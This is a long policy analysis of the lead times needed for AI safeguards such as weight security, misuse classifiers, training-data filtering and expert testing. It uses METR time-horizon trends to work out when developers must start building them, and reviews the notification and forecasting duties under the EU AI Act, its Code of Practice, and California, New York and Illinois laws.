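The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Its five security levels (SL) describe the strongest attackers a company should be able to stop:

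| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND warned that if AI advanced quickly, companies would have to start investing immediately, and invest far more than they were on course to. Most still have a long way to go. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. This is an informed guess, because companies don't publish their levels.

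*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out what the highest security level, SL5, would require. Its first version has 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, which companies must plan years ahead. It aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which allows roughly two to four years. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which Nevo wrote for the think tank IFP, also calls for two to three years of coordination across the US government. Both timelines are still plans. No company has publicly reached SL5, and large building projects often run late.

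A full training run takes two to six months, so a developer that starts work on SL5 on the first day of pre-training will finish that work long after training ends.

### Misuse filters and expert tests

Misuse filters, or classifiers, are separate models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can build most of a filter in advance but has to check it against the finished model. If the filter isn't good enough, the developer can postpone the release. Anthropic paused the general release of new leading models in 2026 because its classifiers did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

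Expert tests can also delay a release. Testing one bottleneck skill can take a couple of weeks, and a large study with human participants can take months. Recruiting experts and arranging their access to the model don't depend on its abilities, so a developer can do both early. Johnson reports that Anthropic now has outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, working inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, so they should be able to start testing a new model sooner.

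Neither safeguard stops a thief, who can run the stolen model without the filter.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. Every copy of the weights then has this protection. However, the developer has to choose what to remove before pre-training begins. If it later discovers that it should have removed more, it can't simply delete the knowledge from the model. Retraining from scratch takes months and, for the largest models, costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

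For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. They tested the models on general knowledge and on biological questions that served as a proxy for knowledge useful to an attacker. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the biological questions when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options. Filtering barely changed their general abilities.

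The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it processes harmful content. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on questions without answer choices. Filtering had a clearer advantage against retraining. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the post-training methods did. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a thief with the right documents could get around some of the protection.

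Knowledge of cyberattacks is harder to filter out, because it also helps people write and defend software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights for anyone to download. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering reversed only about a sixth of the improvement.

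Moonshot probably made this change after pre-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with most of the differences in post-training. If so, a developer can still filter post-training data late in development, but whatever the base model learned about hacking remains. That may be one reason the score fell so little.

| Safeguard | Approximate lead time | Can the developer finish it after training? |
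|---|---|---|
| SL5 weight security | Two to four years | Only by leaving the weights exposed in the meantime |
| Filtering of pre-training data | A decision before pre-training | No, it would have to train again |
| Misuse filters | No published estimate | Yes, if the release waits |
| Expert tests | Days to months | Yes, if the release waits |

### METR's time horizon

METR calls its measure of task length the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it after timing skilled people on a range of software and AI research tasks and giving the same tasks to AI models. The standard method assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

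chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. With invented values of h = 4 hours and b = 0.8, the model succeeds at 75 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 16-hour tasks. An attacker who can try repeatedly may therefore get useful work from a model on tasks well beyond its time horizon.

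In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the 3.6-month doubling time in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In March 2025, the time horizon of the best models was about an hour. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

### When work on a safeguard must start

The formula for the safety buffer also shows when work on a safeguard must start, with the lead time L in place of the time between tests. If ability doubles every d months, the developer must start no later than the point at which

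ability = threshold × 2^(−L/d).

For a safeguard that takes twelve months,

2^(−12/3.6) = 2^(−3.33) ≈ 0.10.

Work on safeguards must start when the best model has about a tenth of the threshold ability. Adding a safety buffer for the time between tests would mean starting even earlier.

| Lead time | Latest start, as a share of the threshold | Latest start for a threshold of 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
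| 6 weeks | 77% | 31 hours |
| 3 months | 56% | 22 hours |
| 12 months | 10% | 4 hours |
| 24 months | 1% | 24 minutes |
| 36 months | 0.1% | 2 minutes |

Public models have a time horizon of 27 hours and are about two months away from a threshold of 40 hours. A developer that begins a twelve-month security project today should design it for models with a time horizon of about 270 hours.

The result depends on the doubling time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a twelve-month project could start when the time horizon was at 30 per cent of the threshold and still finish in time. If the time horizon was in fact doubling every 3.6 months, a developer that relied on the old trend would finish almost six months after the threshold was crossed.

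The latest doubling time appears to be a fairly reliable description of METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A change of that size would put the starting point for a twelve-month project between 8 and 12 per cent of the threshold.

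It is harder to tell how capable a particular model is. Cotra cites a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, models take 13 months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top. The uncertainty about one model can therefore span as much time as the whole lead time, and a developer that waits for a precise measurement may start work on safeguards a year late.

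Equal multiples also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rule of a tenth is reasonable for thresholds of many hours, but the table's starting points of 24 minutes and 2 minutes are much less reliable and mainly show that the work should have started long ago.

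METR's tasks mostly involve software, and other dangerous abilities may grow at a different rate. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The 3.6-month figure is therefore a better guide to cyberattacks than to laboratory work on biological weapons.

The doubling time could also shrink further as AI takes over more AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, work on a safeguard that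 takes twelve months would have to start when capability was at 1 per cent of the threshold.

### Anthropic's early safeguards and its training delay

In May 2025, Anthropic activated safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for a new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. It did so because its tests could not clearly rule out, as they had for earlier models, that the model would give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic continued its evaluation after activating the safeguards.

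The safeguards combined misuse filters with stronger weight security, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them out, which gives security staff time to notice.

Anthropic could act early only because the safeguards were ready. It had first described the ASL-3 standard in September 2023, 20 months before it acted. In 20 months, ability grows about sevenfold if it doubles every seven months, and about 47-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. A company that took as long to prepare its next safeguards would have to start while its models were far below the threshold. ASL-3 is also a much smaller project than SL5, because it was not designed to stop state hackers who specifically target the company.

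In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier Claude model to gain time to improve its weight security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says that no security incident prompted the decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

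The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Its median estimate is a delay of two to three days, though its members think this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the postponed run can start with better methods and make up much of the lost time.

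Anthropic's security team gets six more weeks before the new weights exist. If its work is nearly finished, that could be enough to protect the model from the first day of pre-training, but six weeks makes little difference to a project that needs two more years. Moving 100 employees could matter more if it shortens the lead time.

### Early building, slower training or limited access

If every developer built strong safeguards early, none would need an accurate forecast. But some would pay for protection that their models never need, which is a serious problem for small companies and less so for leading ones. When capability grows tenfold in a year, a leading developer whose current model stays below the threshold will probably need the safeguard for its next one. The developer can also start with the safeguards that take longest, such as secure buildings and trained staff, and leave quicker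 ones until a forecast or checkpoint test indicates they are needed.

Slower training leaves more time to prepare every safeguard. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the starting point for a twelve-month project would rise from 10 to 31 per cent of the threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing capability growth so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

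These measures would delay superintelligence by months at most. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone it by about four months and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other. Four months might be enough to finish a misuse filter or an expert study, but not to reach SL5 security.

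A slowdown long enough to reach SL5 would have to last years. Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement, because the US lead over China is too short for the US to slow down alone for long. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Even if Lifland is right, a developer can't plan its security around an agreement that doesn't yet exist.

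Limiting access is the easiest of the three to do at short notice. Anthropic has paused releases, and it restricted its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei described such delays as costly, but they work well when misuse filters or expert tests are unfinished, because users can do little harm with a model they can't reach. Restricting staff access also gives insiders fewer opportunities to steal the weights. It doesn't stop outside hackers from copying them, so a developer that has neglected weight security would have to fall back on emergency measures.

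## European Union law: notice before training ends and forecasts of risk tiers

The European Union's binding AI Act requires developers to report a very large model based on its planned training compute. Developers that follow the voluntary Code of Practice also forecast when their models will reach a new level of dangerous capability. Predicting compute is easy, but developers usually do it shortly before training. Forecasting capability is much harder, but a company can do it before it has planned a particular model, early enough to start work on securing model weights.

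### Notice of a very large model

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

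Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". In the second case, the duty rests on a prediction. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, notice may be due before training ends if the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to pass the threshold.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP must still track its compute during and after training. If it plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the permitted error of 30 per cent means the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The developer doesn't have to notify at the start, but it must do so within two weeks of learning that the total will pass the threshold.

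The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer calculated it. It doesn't have to cover the model's likely abilities or its security.

In principle, the Commission could also make capability a trigger for notification. Article 51 already allows it to add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities. Like Ruan and colleagues' method, it relies on benchmark scores, which a planned model doesn't have. If the Commission adopted such a test, developers would have to predict those scores. They would also have to predict their rivals' progress, because the level of capability that the Commission considers high-impact rises as the most advanced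 models improve.

### When a developer knows

The Act doesn't define when it "becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared six possible moments for the notice, from infrastructure planning to the end of training. Notice during planning would give the regulator the most time but rely on a very uncertain compute estimate, while notice at the end would give an exact figure too late to prevent anything. They recommend the point at which the developer settles the configuration and commits its chips, because it then has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the compute.

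They are less consistent about when this happens. Their detailed timeline puts it between a few days and two weeks before training, but their summary recommends a first notice three to four weeks before, when developers typically finalise their compute allocation. Either date gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, time to prepare its own tests. Neither leaves enough time for a year-long security project.

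Erben and colleagues would add a second report when training is complete and a third when the model is final. They also want the first notice to include the type and number of chips, the shortest and longest expected training times and the planned completion date. A footnote mentions a more ambitious idea, in which developers predict a model's test results from early evaluations and regulators may impose extra requirements on developers who predict badly.

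Their proposal assumes that training has a clear beginning. Some developers may start updating their models continuously, without a single moment when they commit chips to training. Erben and colleagues suggest that, in that case, notice could be due when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

The Commission's guidelines are looser because they require an estimate before the run but don't specify how long before. A developer that makes its estimate the day before training starts could therefore notify almost two weeks into the run. If it reserved the chips months earlier, though, the Commission could argue that it already knew then and has missed the deadline. The table shows the latest dates for an invented example, using the 64-day run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the first section. It includes two documents that the Code requires,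 explained later in this section.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December | The developer estimates the compute |
| 1 January | Pre-training begins |
| 3 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
| About 18 January | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 31 January | Last day to confirm a Safety and Security Framework, if the developer notified on 3 January |
| Early March | Pre-training ends |
| 1 July | Release, with a Model Report due |

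The guidelines leave some doubt about when the main duties begin. They apply the systemic-risk rules once a model meets the condition in Article 51, which would be about 18 January. But they also say that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and that the developer must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the lifecycle. A cautious developer would therefore be ready to meet these duties by 1 January.

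### Forecasts that contest the classification

A capability forecast already has one formal use under the Act. With its notice, a developer may argue that its model exceeds the compute threshold but doesn't pose systemic risk. Under the guidelines, it should support this argument with evidence of the model's actual or expected capabilities, which can include benchmark results forecast from scaling laws. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe their training techniques, the tools they expect the model to use and the length of text it can handle. These details help show whether the forecast accounts for gains made after pre-training.

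The procedure puts most of the risk of error on the developer. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't argue that planned safeguards make the model harmless, since a model that needs safeguards still poses a risk. If the Commission accepts the developer's case, the duties end, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially or its information turns out to be seriously wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

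This arrangement still gives developers a reason to forecast low. Forecasters have underestimated AI on Cybench and on a virology test even without that incentive, so the Commission has good reason to ask for a range as well as a single score. Erben and colleagues add that developers will find it hard to make the case before the model exists, though they can compare its design with those of existing models.

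The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as one with systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This could cover a small model trained using a much larger one. However, someone must first notice the model, and the duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision.

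### Models in training or kept inside the company

Most of the Act concerns products that companies supply in the European Union. It defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model in training seems to fit that exception, yet Article 52 can require notice of it.

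The Commission's guidelines treat all of a developer's work on a model, from the large pre-training run onwards, as one lifecycle, and they address companies that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". On this reading, a developer that plans a European release has duties from the start of the run. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle whether this reading of the law is correct.

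The law is less clear about a model that a company uses but doesn't release. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question how far the Act covers other internal use. Some arguments for coverage come from Article 2(1), which, for example, extends the Act to AI systems whose output is used in the EU. But Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release.

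| Situation | Do the systemic-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| In training for a planned EU release | Yes, according to the Commission |
| In internal use that is essential to a customer service or affects people's rights in the EU | Yes, according to the Commission |
| In internal use only for AI research | Unclear, because the research exemptions may apply |

Internal AI research is the most important of these cases, because companies increasingly use their best models to build better ones. A company could describe this work as research, but the Commission could reply that it is essential to the products the company sells. Internal use can also last a long time. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and a company might never release some models.

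On a narrow reading of the Act, a company never becomes a model's provider if it trains the model, has the weights stolen and then cancels the release. The Commission's broader reading would at least cover the period when the company was planning to release the model.

### Forecasts of the next risk tier

The Code of Practice is more demanding. Each company that signs it writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages its models' risks. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the company must normally define systemic risk tiers for each risk, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company also outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier.

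Measure 1.1 then requires the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Under Measure 3.5, it should make its best efforts to gather useful evidence for these estimates from models already in use.

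This forecast covers the company's whole line of models, so the company can make it before planning the run that will cross the next tier. Together with the list of safeguards, the forecast also shows when work on those safeguards should begin. Suppose a company estimates a 20 per cent chance that one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far within six months, a 50 per cent chance within 12 months and an 80 per cent chance within 18 months. Suppose also that the security required for the next tier takes 12 months to build.

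| When work starts | When the security is ready | Chance that the crossing comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Six months ago | In 6 months | 20% |
| Today | In 12 months | 50% |
| In six months | In 18 months | 80% |

The Code requires the company to make the forecast but doesn't specify an acceptable chance of being late. Measure 4.2 calls for action if a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable "soon", but doesn't define "soon". Two companies could therefore make the same forecast and start work a year apart without either clearly breaking the Code.

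Companies must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. They then have five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the earlier example, a company that signs up with its first large model could confirm its forecast on 31 January, almost halfway through pre-training. An established signatory should already have a forecast from its earlier models.

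A signatory must also review its Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework has become inadequate. In the review, it considers how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Abilities may grow tenfold in that time, so a signatory that waits for the annual review could be working from a badly outdated forecast. SL5 security may take two to four years, much longer than the 12 months the review covers, though Measure 1.1 does not prevent a signatory from forecasting further ahead.

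The companies' freedom to define their own tiers is a more serious weakness. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office must enforce the law using definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. The same problem affects the forecasts. A company that sets its next tier very high can honestly predict that it won't reach that tier for years, while a more cautious company with equally capable models predicts that it will reach its own next tier within a month. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

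The forecasting duty applies only to companies that sign the Code. Others must comply with the Act by different means and show the Commission how they do so, for example by comparing their safeguards with the Code's. The Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It may also treat a signatory's commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine.

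### Security for expected capabilities

Measure 6.1 is where the Code most directly links weight security to prediction. It requires a signatory to set a Security Goal, which states the kinds of attackers its security should stop, and to take into account the current and expected capabilities of its models. If a company expects its next model to attract state hackers, it should plan for them now. The Future of Life Institute's text lists RAND's report on securing model weights as a relevant guide, though the Code doesn't require any particular level on RAND's scale.

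Measure 6.2 lets the company introduce its security in stages as the model becomes more capable. This saves money on protections the company can add quickly, such as tighter limits on staff access. But if a secure facility takes two years to build, the company still has to start two years before the model needs it.

The Code exempts any model that is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But every new model starts out weaker than the best public models and may overtake them during training. If a company applied the exemption to early checkpoints, it would have to detect when its model overtook the public ones and have its security ready by then. It would be safer to judge the exemption by the expected capabilities of the finished model.

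The Code calls for another forecast when the company releases the model. In its Model Report to the AI Office, the company describes how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including the techniques it will use, how future models may differ in capability and what new safeguards it intends to add. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and Measure 7.6 also requires an update after significant changes. At METR's doubling time, abilities grow about threefold in six months.

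These reports could warn the AI Office about the next model while it is still in training, but they don't bind the company to its plans. The Code's opening principles state that the Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. This makes it easier for companies to be frank, but a company's forecast can also turn out wrong without the company breaching any duty.

### Pooled forecasts

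A company may not want to reveal when it expects its next advance, so Measure 1.1 lets signatories draw on surveys and combined forecasts produced with other companies. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce discussed pooling forecasts anonymously. According to the European Commission, signatories set up the taskforce to apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it.

Pooling would be especially useful to the regulator. Suppose that five companies each see a 20 per cent chance of exceeding a tier within six months. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one company does so is

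1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent.

No single company's forecast would look alarming, but the AI Office would know to prepare. However, companies use similar methods and chips, so the chances are not independent and the true figure would probably be lower.

The calculation is meaningful only if the companies forecast the same tier, but the Code lets each company define its own tiers. Combining forecasts also doesn't remove errors that all the forecasters share, such as the AI Digest survey's low forecast for Cybench. And a company deciding on its security needs a forecast for its own next model, based on training plans that an anonymous average would hide.

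The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on pooling. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the July 2026 meeting and does not mention pooling. At that meeting, the Office presented ways to learn from how people use released models. It also said that companies should rely only in exceptional circumstances on clauses that let them advance their models because competitors may be deploying unsafe ones. Such a clause could weaken a tier forecast, since a company might correctly predict that its model will reach a risk tier and then use a rival's behaviour to justify going ahead without the planned safeguards.

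### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards or the recall of a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed parts of the Act in 2026, but it seems not to have changed the notification procedure, because the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online text current to 27 July 2026, marks no changes to that article.

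The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess risks and secure their models. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments and security in response.

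It is unclear how well signatories have forecast their own tiers. Measures 1.1 and 1.4 put the estimates in a document for the AI Office, but neither measure requires a company to publish them or compare them with actual outcomes. Companies publish some information about compliance; OpenAI, for example, has outlined how its safety and security work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But judging a forecast requires the original estimate, the definition of the tier and the test results of later models.

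The AI Office could ask for all three under its new powers, but it also needs people who can assess them. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to track leading-edge AI developments. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and a safety team of 100. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and in November 2026 it briefed an advisory body on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. An open letter summarised by Uuk argues that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to check claims about compute and test results independently. With that evidence, the Office could also check whether a company's forecast matched its data.

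## United States law: which duties begin before release

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the largest models, while federal testing of new models is voluntary. The state laws cover developers based on training compute, but none requires a forecast of what a model will be able to do. They mostly let each developer decide, in a document it writes itself, what precautions to take during training.

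### The 2023 order on planned training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report planned training runs to the federal government, so the government could learn of a run before it began. The duty depended on the size of the run, not on a prediction of the model's abilities. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure the states later adopted, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a note by the law firm McDermott.

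President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). His June 2026 order on new models has no provision for notice of planned training runs.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), Wiener moved away from direct mandates in SB 53 and relied on transparency and reporting.

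AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which covers a company once it has "initiated the training of" a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company plans 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the law covers it from the first day of training, because the planned total is 1.1 × 10^26. A new company that is still reserving chips has no duties yet, because it has not started training.

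The most demanding duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. A start-up that has raised billions but has little revenue would only have to issue a basic report at release and report serious incidents.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer sets capability thresholds and tests for them, applies safeguards based on the results, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. It covers all the developer's frontier models, so an established developer already has a framework when it plans its next training run.

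The developer decides what the framework requires. A California State Assembly committee noted that an earlier draft of the bill prescribed no particular standards, and the enacted text doesn't specify how strong the security for model weights must be or when it must be ready. A company could comply by promising to stop government hackers from the first day of training, or by promising to improve its security after a test finds a dangerous ability, as long as it kept its promise.

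A company could therefore create a duty based on predicted capability by writing one into its framework. It could later remove the duty if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

The definitions leave some doubt about whether the duty to describe weight security covers partly trained models. The duty applies to the weights of "frontier models", which are models that each "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the duty does not cover a model's weights during the first two months of a four-month run that uses 2 × 10^26 operations at constant speed. A court might reject that reading, since the law plainly covers developers whose runs have only just begun.

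A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, so use by the company's own staff doesn't count.

A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. At METR's doubling time, models' abilities grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months.

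Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The theft of a model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury.

California may move the starting point earlier. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering how well a company can tell before training whether the law will cover it. The Legislature would have to make any change.

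### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to requiring security before training. The first version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required a company to publish and implement a safety and security protocol before starting a training run that would make it a large developer. A large developer was one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and $100 million on frontier models in total.

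The protocol had to describe protections against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, but it could leave out testing procedures. Requiring security first makes sense because the model's capabilities could not yet be measured. Planned spending triggered the duty, and a company can estimate spending far more easily than capability. Oddly, established developers needed a protocol only before they deployed a model.

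The New York State Legislature left the pre-training duty out of the version it passed in June 2025. That version still counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for development and testing, so companies needed safeguards in place before their staff used the model for ordinary work. It also required companies to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

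The final version dropped both rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies California's definitions, framework, release report and internal-use summaries. It is stricter in places, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days and requiring the state to agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months.

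New York also imposes a duty that can apply before training. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the regulator will not learn from it that a very large training run is about to start.

### Illinois and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent annual audits of AI developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure statements are due from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

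Under the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops a frontier model, as in New York. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The yearly penalty is about half a per cent of the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices.

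The definition of a developer in this version covers anyone who starts training a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. It lacks California's words "intends to use", so a new developer might argue that it has no duties until its training run passes 10^26 operations.

The auditor sees unredacted documents and checks whether the company followed the law, including its own framework. If the framework requires a certain level of security during training, the auditor can establish whether the company provided it. But the audit is annual, so it may take place after a training run has ended. It also can't make up for a framework that requires too little.

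### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes it as a break with the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

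Companies can ask the government to assess models that are still under development. If a model qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Assessment could therefore begin with a training checkpoint, although the 30-day access period comes shortly before the first outside release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence.

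The only trigger is a measured ability in cybersecurity. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is enough to test one or two bottleneck skills, but not to run a large study with human participants.

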